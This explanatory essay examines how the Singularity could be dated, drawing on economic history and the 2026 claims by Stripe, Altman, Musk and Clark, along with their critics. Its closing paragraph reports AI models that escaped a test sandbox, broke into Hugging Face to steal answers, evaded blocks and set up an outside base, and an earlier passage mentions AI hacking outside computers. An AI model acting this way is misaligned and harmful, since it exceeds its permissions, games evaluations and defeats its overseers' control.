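Altman's essay contains a better basis for a date. He pointed out that people can use AI to do faster AI research, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". If it allowed them to do ten years of research in one year, or in one month, the rate of progress would be "quite different". A speedup of 10 or 120 times would show on any chart, but Altman was describing it only as a possibility. His evidence for 2025 was that some scientists said they were two or three times as productive as before, and such impressions have proved unreliable. By this criterion the takeoff had not yet started, unless the larval stage counts as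 its start.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that on Altman's view, people could treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. This makes the view hard to test, because any progress would confirm it. Fortune contrasted it with Kurzweil's version, which it described as an unmistakable break, though Kurzweil's answer to Kelly was much closer to Altman's view. The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’* reported that Altman said again in 2026 that there had been no single tipping point.

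### A horizon that keeps its distance

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region that nothing, including light, can escape. People outside can't see past it, and anyone who crosses it can't come back. Writers on the Singularity have borrowed both features, and each would imply a different date for it.

In *The Singularity is not what you think*, the Canadian futurist Dvorsky (2008) defined the Singularity only by the limit on what outsiders can see, calling it a "blind-spot in our predictive thinking". In his view it is neither an event nor a process. Descriptions of it as a rapid takeoff or a change lasting decades are predictions, and if one came true, that description would replace the word "Singularity". He expected the blind spot to disappear as people approached it, so people in the future wouldn't use the word at all.

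If he is right, the blind spot may always stay the same distance ahead. Suppose people can always make useful forecasts 20 years ahead. In 2008 the blind spot began in 2028, and in 2026 it begins in 2046, so people would never reach it.

However, people can still reach a receding horizon if the range of useful forecasts shrinks. If the range is 20 years in 2026 and falls by six months every year, the horizon recedes by six months a year, and people reach it in 2066, when the range has fallen to zero. If the range falls by a full year every year, the horizon stays at 2046. The objection that horizons recede therefore works only if people's ability to forecast doesn't get worse.

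A forecasting range is hard to measure because it depends on what is being forecast. Astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than a couple of weeks ahead. A usable criterion would have to specify which forecasts count and how accurate they must be. For example, the Singularity might begin when experts' five-year forecasts of technology became no better than guesses. Nobody could confirm that date until five years later, and it would also depend on whether the experts could use AI to make their forecasts.

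Vinge's description of the Singularity as a point where people must discard their models of the world is a vaguer test, and too easy to pass. The writer Blake Elias objects that scientists discard models all the time, when a new one is simpler or more accurate, or when the old one has failed badly in a single case. Technology has already changed civilisation in ways nobody predicted, and Elias can't find a distinct point at which this began.

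Kurzweil also preferred to compare the Singularity to an event horizon rather than an infinity, but he thought that seeing past it was difficult rather than impossible. People can infer something about the inside of a black hole, and he believed they could likewise make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. The limit on what people can foresee is then a matter of degree, so it can't provide a sharp boundary.

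### Crossing without noticing

Nick Bostrom told Business Insider in 2026 that people might be unable to tell exactly when they had crossed into the Singularity (reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). He compared this point of no return to the event horizon of a black hole. Someone who falls in glides over the horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". *The event horizon is near*, an essay that makes a similar comparison, adds that the person falling always sees the horizon as further down.

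The physics of event horizons suits Bostrom's purpose well. A place is inside an event horizon if light from there will never escape. That depends on later events, including how much more matter falls in, so no measurement at the moment of crossing can show whether the horizon has been crossed. By analogy, the Singularity could have an exact start that nobody alive at the time could detect.

This is useful only if someone says what can no longer escape. The most natural answer is that people could no longer stop or reverse the change. This criterion differs from Dvorsky's because people could lose the ability to forecast years before or after they lost the ability to stop or reverse the change. For example, a canoeist who has drifted too close to a waterfall to paddle back can still predict the next minute very well.

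Elias suggests a related test, which is whether technology would keep working and improving if every human disappeared. At present it wouldn't, because the data centres would rust and the factories would stop. A technology that could maintain and develop itself without people would differ in kind from today's. But the test would be hard to apply, because the experiment can't be run and different industries would probably pass in different decades.

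### Dusk has no first second

The argument from vagueness applies to every gradual change, including those in which the growth rate rises. It is easiest to see with nightfall. At noon it isn't night. One second can't make the difference between night and not night, so it isn't night a second after noon, or a second after that. Repeating this step 43,200 times leads to the absurd conclusion that it isn't night at midnight.

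The conclusion is plainly false, though philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some hold that there is an exact last second before night, but nobody can know which second it is. Others hold that there are several reasonable places to draw the line, and that a statement is true if it holds for every one of those places. On the second view, it can be true that night fell between six and eight o'clock even though there was no exact second when it fell. On either view, someone can correctly say that the Singularity began in a certain decade without being able to name the day.

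When people need a sharper boundary for dusk, they agree on one. Civil twilight ends when the centre of the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, nautical twilight when it is 12 degrees below, and astronomical twilight when it is 18 degrees below. Each rule has a practical use. When nautical twilight ends, for example, sailors can no longer make out the horizon. The three endings usually come within an hour or two of each other. In London in mid-June, however, the sun never sinks 18 degrees below the horizon, so astronomical twilight lasts until dawn.

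These conventions work because day and night are both long and fairly stable compared with the time between them. The same would be true of a change from one steady growth rate to another. Suppose annual growth in world output rises from 3 per cent to 30 per cent along an S-shaped curve:

*g*(*t*) = 3 + 27 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − 2040)/2))

Here *g* is the growth rate in year *t*, and half the rise has happened by 2040. Defining a period requires choosing how much of the rise should have happened by its start and by its end.

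| Share of the rise complete at the start and end | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 2036 | 2044 | 9 years |
| 5% and 95% | 2034 | 2046 | 12 years |
| 1% and 99% | 2031 | 2049 | 18 years |

The choice doubles the length of the period but leaves its midpoint at 2040. A steady exponential has no such midpoint. Under all three choices, growth was in transition from 2036 to 2044 but not in 2025 or 2055.

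The earliest of these starts would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations, since one per cent of the rise is only about a quarter of a percentage point of growth. It would also be hard to date the start while it was happening, because the shares in the table depend on the final growth rate. In 2036 nobody could know whether growth would settle at 30 per cent, at 10 per cent, or back at 3.

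### Dating the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is a past change on which these ideas can be tested. Textbooks usually date it in Britain from about 1760 to between 1830 and 1840. The historian Arnold Toynbee dated its start to 1760 in lectures published in 1884, and T. S. Ashton put the years 1760–1830 in the title of his short 1948 history.

The American economist Walt Rostow tried to give the change stricter limits. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he described a "take-off", a period of two or three decades after which growth becomes normal. He set three conditions. Investment had to rise from 5 per cent of national income or less to more than 10 per cent. At least one substantial branch of manufacturing had to grow quickly. And the country needed political and social institutions that would make this growth last.

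Rostow chose his numbers by assuming that it takes about £3.50 of new capital to raise yearly output by £1. Investing 5 per cent of income then raises output by about 1.4 per cent a year, which population growth can easily match. Investing 10 per cent raises it by about 2.9 per cent a year, enough to make people steadily richer. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, criticised the scheme at a 1960 conference on Rostow's work. He argued that a stage of growth must have measurable features that distinguish it from the stages before and after, which is close to what a dated Singularity requires. He found that Rostow's take-off was hard to distinguish from the stages on either side, and that the figures for several countries did not show investment doubling within Rostow's dates. He also thought the condition about institutions was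 circular, because Rostow identified the right institutions by the growth they were supposed to explain.

In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates of British growth. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had earlier estimated that output per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Crafts put it at only about 0.5 per cent. Much of the difference arose because earlier statisticians had given too much weight to the cotton industry, which was growing very fast but was a small part of the economy in the eighteenth century. An industry that grows by 10 per cent a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to total growth if it makes up 3 per cent of the economy.

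Crafts's investment figures also contradict Rostow. They show investment rising from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 8 per cent in 1801 and 12 per cent in 1831, so it took about seventy years to double instead of twenty. Rostow had stated his conditions clearly enough for later economists to discover that his dates were wrong.

Crafts and Harley still accepted that Britain's economy had changed. Around 1760 about half of British men worked in farming, and by 1840 fewer than 30 per cent did. Output per person grew slowly at first, but the growth persisted and later sped up, whereas earlier periods of growth had faded. Britain had a different kind of economy in 1840 than in 1760, even though the change did not fit within any twenty-year period. Their work undermined Rostow's dates but did not make the usual ones, 1760 to 1830 or 1840, unreasonable.

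The revision also shows that how smooth a change looks depends on what is measured. A historian can reasonably describe a sudden break in cotton production in the late eighteenth century, but total output shows a slow acceleration over several generations.

According to AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, near-term growth should be slower if the revolution began a new growth mode than if it was part of a continuous acceleration.

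### Did the Singularity end in 1918?

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the Singularity has already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and wrote that it was over by the close of 1918. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but supported it by listing things people expect from the Singularity and marking each as already fulfilled. The list includes exponential technological growth that even brilliant forecasters failed to predict, a disorienting transformation of human life, the end of old limits of space and time, and a fusion of people with machines. It also includes vast, inhuman systems that process information and keep expanding, by which he meant markets and bureaucracies.

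Shalizi's list is a good answer to anyone who defines the Singularity as rapid and disorienting change, but the change he describes does not involve machine intelligence. He said that markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". People still designed the steam engines and the telegraph, so nothing in the period corresponds to Good's loop. In 2005, Vinge considered the printing press, agriculture and fire as comparisons, and thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest.

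Shalizi's Singularity works poorly as a dated period because he gave no starting year and no quantity to measure. The First World War ended in late 1918, but nothing on his list stopped or reached a particular level then. Technology, markets and bureaucracies have kept growing since, so by his own list the Singularity could equally well still be going on. He also chose the items after the events. "Fusion of humanity and machines" is loose enough to cover a factory worker in 1850 or a person with a brain implant in 2050.

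The argument most needs a reason why those years differ from the ones before, and the economic historian Brad DeLong supplied a difference in kind that doesn't depend on the shape of a chart. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) writes that before 1800 the economy worked much the same way at the end of any century as it had at the beginning. Economic change was so slow that it formed the background to history. Since about 1750, changes in how people produce and consume things have driven history forward.

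DeLong agrees with Shalizi that the Singularity is in the past, but he uses several sets of dates.

| Source | What it dates | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton | Industrial Revolution in Britain | 1760 | 1830 |
| Rostow | Britain's take-off | 1783 | 1802 |
| DeLong, introduction to the reposted essay | "The real singularity in human history" | 1776 | 1914 |
| DeLong, 2013 essay | Stage that opened up the possibilities | 1750 | 1870 |
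| DeLong, 2013 essay | Stage that set the lasting patterns | 1870 | 2010 |
| Shalizi | The long nineteenth century | none given | 1918 |

The starting years, excluding DeLong's second stage, are within about 35 years of each other, while the ending years are more than a century apart. People find it easier to agree that something new has begun than that it has finished, probably because they can compare the start with the old way of life but have no similar standard for the end.

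Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past transition, including the Industrial Revolution, was a strict singularity, because societies eventually brought each disruption under control with new norms and institutions. Shalizi could accept this history and keep his claim, since his list does not include control. But if the definition includes Makrehchi's condition that societies never regain control, nobody can say that a Singularity has started until it is clear that institutions will never catch up.

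The end date also depends on the place. DeLong considers the transformation still incomplete. When he wrote, only 10 per cent of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and many others lived much as their ancestors had before industry. He expects the rest of the transformation to take up much of the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. If so, a change that began in Britain around 1750 will have taken more than 300 years to reach everyone.

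## Do uneven abilities and slow adoption rule out a single transition?

The Industrial Revolution transformed Britain's cotton mills decades before it changed the British economy as a whole, and it reached most other countries later still. Several critics expect machine intelligence to spread just as unevenly. Machines surpass people at one task at a time, organisations take years to use what machines can do, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Depending on which critics are right, the transition may take much longer than supporters of the idea think, split into several, or never begin.

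### One ability at a time

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for proposing smart contracts, argued in a 2011 blog post that machines have been taking over mental work piece by piece for centuries. They began with arithmetic on mechanical calculators, and in the twentieth century they took on logic, then accounting and linear algebra, then typesetting. Each of these operations had its own period of exponential or faster growth, but intelligence in general did not. Around 1900, mental arithmetic was a main sign of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one a person does, and hardly anyone minds.

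Szabo expected this pattern to continue because modern economies reward specialisation. He thought that even if someone built a machine with general intelligence, specialised machines would easily outcompete it. This has not held up well, since AI companies now sell the same general-purpose models to lawyers, programmers and doctors. He was more accurate in predicting that machines would improve fastest at tasks a computer can simulate accurately, because simulation gives them the feedback they need to learn.

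Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, argue in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, which learns continuously by acting in the world. A language model has no body or needs, but it was trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. It drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at some things any child can do. In their view, it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent, so there can be no date on which machines become more intelligent than humans.

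If the Singularity is the point when machines surpass people, uneven abilities make it hard to date. Electronic computers surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. A transition measured from the first victory to the last has already lasted eighty years, and it may never end if people stay ahead at even one task.

Other definitions don't need a ladder. Davidson adds up very different tasks by their economic value, and the total can cross a threshold even if the tasks have nothing else in common. The total rises faster if machines master many tasks at about the same time. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable tasks. The total rises by 2 percentage points a year if machines master them at an even pace over 50 years, but by 20 points a year if one general-purpose model masters 60 of them within three years. So Szabo's history of separate inventions is a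 good reason to expect a slow change only if future abilities also arrive separately.

Riemer and Peter also object that today's models can't make themselves smarter. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the tasks it carries out. Producing a smarter model takes another training run, which people have to start. According to The Week, Bostrom compares current AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. This limitation is real, but Good's loop requires a machine to design a better successor, not to change itself, and fixed parameters don't prevent that.

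### From the laboratory to the workplace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving quickly but expect its effects to arrive slowly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" despite their enormous effects. They divide the path from discovery to economic effects into four steps. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as coding assistants. Early users find out what the products are good for. Finally, organisations change how they work, and laws and training change with them.

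Narayanan illustrated the last step with the electrification of factories in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machinery through belts and gears. Factory owners first tried replacing steam with electricity, which did not work. They benefited only after they learned to deliver power wherever a machine needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. Narayanan expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI as well. He thinks they have hardly started, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

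Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is working out what customers need, testing and maintaining the software, and understanding it well enough to be responsible for it. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and nothing else changed, a project would still take 70 per cent as long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but on Narayanan's estimate they would not finish projects nearly eight times as fast.

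Narayanan also distinguishes ability from reliability. An AI system that completes 70 per cent of its tasks may always succeed at the same ones, in which case a business can safely leave those tasks to it. Or it may fail at any given task 30 per cent of the time, in which case someone has to check all its work. His team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose greatly, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

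He concludes from this that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He separates four kinds of progress that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none implies any of the others. For example, a superintelligent machine might design a new medicine quickly, but testing it could still take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. The one exception he allows to his framework is a future discontinuity, perhaps caused by recursive self-improvement, that could make AI's later effects very different from its earlier ones.

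Narayanan and Kapoor therefore still expect a transition, but a longer one. Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganised their work within a couple of decades. But slow adoption would delay the Singularity's effects rather than its start, since AI research could advance beyond anyone's understanding while most offices and hospitals carried on much as before.

### How quickly people are adopting AI

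Consumers have adopted AI far faster than factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Consumers could use it on phones and computers they already owned, whereas factories had to be rebuilt for electricity.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's surveys, the share that use it has been rising but is still well under half. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes a huge gap between what people in various occupations could use AI for and what they do use it for. These workers most often cite concerns about reliability. He adds that many companies that rushed to automate their work with AI agents are discovering the limits and costs, including legal liability when an agent deletes important data.

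This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which people start using a technology long before organisations adapt to it. But surveys that count the firms using AI are a poor guide to how deeply it has changed them. A business that occasionally asks a chatbot to rewrite an email may count as a user, just like one that has reorganised itself around AI.

Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Narayanan points out that machine translation almost matched human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. The number of radiologists has grown, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would almost disappear within five years. The Week quotes the scientist Gary Marcus on the "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of cutting staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. These cases count against sudden mass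 unemployment, but they don't prove that adoption is slow. Narayanan says radiologists are adopting AI enthusiastically, and he thinks demand for their work has grown because AI makes parts of it faster and cheaper.

### A field that can skip the delay

AI developers can avoid much of this delay. A company that trains a better model can use it the same day to write code and run experiments for the next one, without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries to adapt. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI company, counting its AI systems, would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

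Faster AI research could then speed up other fields, because the same model can help a chemist, a lawyer and an engineer. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and eventually become so capable that any calculation about what it can't do will be irrelevant. If this is right, past technologies are a poor guide, because electricity couldn't help people work out how to redesign their factories around it. AI might help firms adapt to it, and new firms that start out with AI would have no old routines to change.

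Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but thinks people use the term for very different achievements. At one extreme, a program suggests thousands of small changes to a model, tests them automatically and keeps those that work, something researchers have been able to do for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects early self-improvement to make models faster and more efficient, because a computer can measure both. He thinks replacing human creativity will take much longer, because nobody knows how to test creativity properly.

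In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), forecasters who expect very rapid progress and proponents of the "normal technology" view agree that AI will behave mostly like a normal technology until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrives, if it ever does. Both sides therefore expect slow adoption today, and it can't settle their dispute. They disagree about whether machines will soon be able to do AI research without people, and how large the effects would be if they could.

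### Ideas that get harder to find

Even if machines take over AI research, progress may become harder as it goes on. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made an early version of this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045.

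They called the obstacle the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their explanation that the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. Evolution has shaped each brain circuit separately, so learning about one reveals little about the next. In other extracts, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they add that scientific breakthroughs come irregularly and not when people predict them. This undermines any date that depends on steady progress in neuroscience.

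AI developers have not needed to understand the brain, so the complexity brake has not slowed them in the way Allen and Greaves expected. It may still slow the fields AI is supposed to transform. Kling, an economist, thinks the same problem affects cancer research and macroeconomics. If so, fast progress in AI might not bring equally fast progress in medicine. A commenter on his post replied that science can also get simpler, as it did when Newton explained a world that had seemed hopelessly complex.

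In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human general intelligence but denies that their intelligence will then grow explosively until it is hundreds or thousands of times greater. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt it: good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow the process, resources and physical laws set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

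Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each catch takes longer than the last. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip design research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because companies spent far more on research.

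The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling required about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling of computing power doubled the research they could do, each doubling would take only 57 per cent as long as the one before (1.14 divided by 2). Progress would slow only if a doubling of computing power increased useful research by less than 14 per cent. Drug development, where research has become far less productive, would be much harder to speed up in this way.

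Bottlenecks might keep the increase that small. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speedup would still be twice what OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement requires. People could struggle to follow ten years of progress in one year.

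Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. He cites studies of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

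However, how fast performance grows depends on the measure. Chess players use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's. A steady gain in Elo points is therefore an exponential gain in that ratio. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is a good candidate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, somewhat slower than the growth in computing used for the largest training runs. But a machine that can complete tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent. If Riemer and Peter are right that there is no single scale of intelligence, nobody can say whether intelligence itself is growing linearly or exponentially, which is a problem for both Thorstad's argument and the hypothesis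 he attacks.

Thorstad comes closer than the other critics to denying the Singularity altogether, because without sustained growth there is no intelligence explosion. But he accepts that growth can be rapid for a while before it levels off, as it was with world population. Such a burst might be easier to date than an explosion with no end, since growth that speeds up and then slows down has a midpoint. Whether it counted as the Singularity would depend on how capable machines became before progress slowed.

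### Different dates for different changes

Narayanan's four kinds of progress could have very different dates. He agrees that AI is already capable enough to transform the economy, but he expects the transformation to take decades. He thinks that some form of recursive self-improvement is achievable in a laboratory, but that humanlike AI is still a long way off. He hopes that machines acting alone will never become superintelligent compared with people who use AI. Marcus similarly doubts that later generations will look back on a single moment as the Singularity.

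These dates would move closer together if self-improvement sped up progress towards humanlike AI and AI helped firms adapt. They would stay far apart in fields that depend on slow physical processes. If an AI system designed a thousand promising drugs in 2030, for example, patients might wait until the 2040s for them, while programmers could use the system's software the same week it was written.

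## Did the Singularity begin in 2026?

Even if the changes arrive years apart, one of them could mark the beginning of the Singularity. In 2026, the technology leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jack Clark, and the payments company Stripe, all announced that it had begun. Only Stripe named a day, and only Stripe and Clark gave anything like a criterion. If the Singularity had begun, either AI should have progressed faster in 2026 than before, or AI systems should have started to improve AI largely by themselves.

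### The announcements

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was the first to make the claim, saying in January that "we have entered the singularity", as Kahn reports in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026). On 22 July he posted much the same words on the social network X. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. He did not say how many such feats a Singularity would take. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017, so they do little to distinguish 2026 from other years.

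Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more careful, saying that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, places the remark after Google's developer conference on 20 May, and adds that Hassabis called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. He seems to have meant that the Singularity was close but had not begun, though Live Science lists him among those who think its early stages are under way.

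Altman said on a podcast on 25 July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he was asked what drives the heads of technology companies and answered that he was now living through something that had seemed a distant dream ten years earlier. He saw no single tipping point, so his claim has no start date. It added little to his 2025 essay, where he had already announced the takeoff.

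Shivam counts a fourth declaration, by Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived. Huang's claim is different, since most writers treat human-level AI as a step towards the Singularity.

### Why Stripe chose 1 January

Stripe processes payments for more than five million businesses, so it can see early when people start companies or sell more. In February its chief executive, Patrick Collison, predicted that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the Singularity, according to Gizmodo's *What if this was how you found out the singularity has begun*. On 29 April he welcomed customers to the company's conference on "day 119 of the singularity". He said in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* that this was "a bit tongue in cheek", "but only a bit".

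Later that day, Collison interviewed Altman on stage. In Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, Collison said that the company had "kind of arbitrarily decided" on 1 January, and Altman called the date "a reasonable enough guess".

By August, Stripe was using the date in a formal letter to its investors. Stripe (2026) called the Singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", then wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Its reason was "a large inflection in long-run trends", and its example was the creation of new firms. Kahn attributes the quotation "the world had entered the singularity" to the letter, but the phrase doesn't appear there. The original wording is more modest, because a company can decide to act as if the Singularity has begun without claiming to have discovered that it has.

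Stripe's business did grow quickly in 2026.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue, first half of 2026 | up 41% | Stripe |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | up 43% | Stripe |
| Growth of Stripe's billing product | 71% | Stripe |
| Rate at which new platforms join | more than doubled | Stripe |
| Companies formed through Stripe's Atlas service | more than doubled | Kahn |
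| New sign-ups | up 50% | Kahn |
| Revenue of the median new business at the same stage | up 50% | Kahn |

These figures are less striking for a company already growing fast. The payments Stripe handled rose by 34 per cent in 2025, the year before its proposed date for the Singularity. Growth in payments isn't strictly comparable with growth in revenue, but the two rates don't suggest that ordinary growth ended at the close of 2025. Stripe also concedes that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, which makes its customers a poor sample of the economy.

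Outside data confirm part of the change in how people start businesses, but the effect is smaller and narrower than Stripe's own numbers suggest. Kahn cites an analysis of US Census Bureau figures by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025 while the formation of larger companies stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents that let one person do work that used to require employees.

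Collison's main exhibit in April was a chart of new businesses launching on Stripe each month since 2019. The number jumped at the start of the pandemic and never fell back to its old level, then began to jump again in early 2026. Nobody thinks the first jump marked a Singularity, because it had an obvious cause unrelated to machine intelligence. A lasting jump in firm creation is therefore not enough, and Stripe's criterion must also specify what caused the jump.

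Stripe does have evidence about the cause. Will Gaybrick, its president of technology and business, described a tool that lets programmers control Stripe by typing commands. Few people used it in its first seven years, but its use surged early in 2026 because AI agents had started using it. Altman likewise thought AI models had crossed some threshold in coding in late 2025 or very early 2026.

This supports a change at about the right time, but not on a particular day. Collison said the company's figures had started to bend "late last year, beginning of this year". Altman recalled two turning points in his own use of OpenAI's coding tool, and New Year's Day is a convenient date between them. The first came with the model GPT-5.2, and the second, which he called "really big", came in the few weeks before the April interview.

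Another guest at the conference proposed a different criterion for the same quarter. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Gross, then responsible for Meta's computing strategy, suggests that the Singularity began when fears about safety started to limit how fast large businesses adopted AI. Collison's criterion had been that businesses were speeding up. Their agreement on the quarter is weak evidence for it, since Gross was responding to a date his host had already announced.

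Stripe also had reasons to favor the claim that the Singularity had begun. In its letter, it announced the purchase of OpenRouter, which directs requests to different AI models. Axios' *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* reports that it paid more than $8 billion. Stripe also argued in the letter that staying private was an advantage in unpredictable times. Gizmodo observes that the people who announce the Singularity either have money at stake or move that money around. Their figures could still be correct, but this is a reason to prefer measurements by people who sell neither AI nor payment services.

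### Clark's claim about science

In May, Jack Clark was still writing about the Singularity as fiction, publishing a short story about what a positive singularity might look like alongside a lecture he had given at Oxford (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). In October, in the Bangkok lecture to finance officials where he described the $44 trillion scenario, he said of the Singularity, "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun," according to Asianet Newsable.

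Clark's criterion was the pace of science. Kahn reports that Clark credited Vinge with the idea that AI speeds up scientific progress until people struggle to keep up, though Vinge had also required superhuman intelligence. Clark's evidence was that AI systems had become much better at difficult problems in mathematics, physics and biology and were starting to contribute to research. He expected a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these support better AI.

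But Clark expected the speed-up itself "in the coming years". By his account, the evidence from 2026 shows that AI can do research, but the faster science that should define the Singularity has yet to arrive. Someone could reasonably call this a beginning, but only of the AI research that would cause the speed-up.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting his criterion. Someone used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to help find a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, and mathematicians confirmed it in July. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, written by a model it had not yet released. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to understand the proofs. Some grieved for the discoveries people would no longer make, while others saw plenty of work left to do.

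If a machine writes proofs much faster than people can read them, people are literally struggling to keep up, but this still differs from a Singularity in mathematics in two ways. First, OpenAI warned that some of the results that proof-checking software had not verified might be wrong, so part of the backlog may turn out to be errors. Second, people can eventually clear the backlog from one large release, and progress would outrun them only if new results kept arriving faster than they could absorb the old ones.

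Mathematics is also an unusually easy field to speed up, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The October papers provide little evidence about biology, where someone still has to grow the cells. They also came out nine months too late to support Stripe's date.

### What the critics tested

Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "Singularity", so he tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them. Kurzweil's definition requires people to merge with machines, which has not happened. There is also no age of abundance. He doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee, though he offers little argument for this.

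That last definition is hard to apply because people can find the details of the future unpredictable and still feel confident about its direction. Stripe's founders, for example, wrote in their letter that wise people's predictions about AI had already failed badly and that the world was getting harder to predict, but they also called it clear that the global economy would grow a great deal.

Marcus spent longer on Good's definition, which requires a machine that far surpasses the cleverest people at everything. Eighteen months earlier he had drawn up ten tasks for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. By Marcus's count, AI could do no more than two of the ten. He has a stake in the result, and a more generous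 judge might have counted more. But Good's machine would have to do all ten and many others, so a dispute over one or two tasks would not change the answer.

Loss of human control was the most disputed definition. Earlier in July, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws, the models had escaped from their sandbox, a closed test environment, and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers. Shivam reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker over several days. The models had changed tactics whenever they were blocked and had set up a base outside OpenAI's systems.

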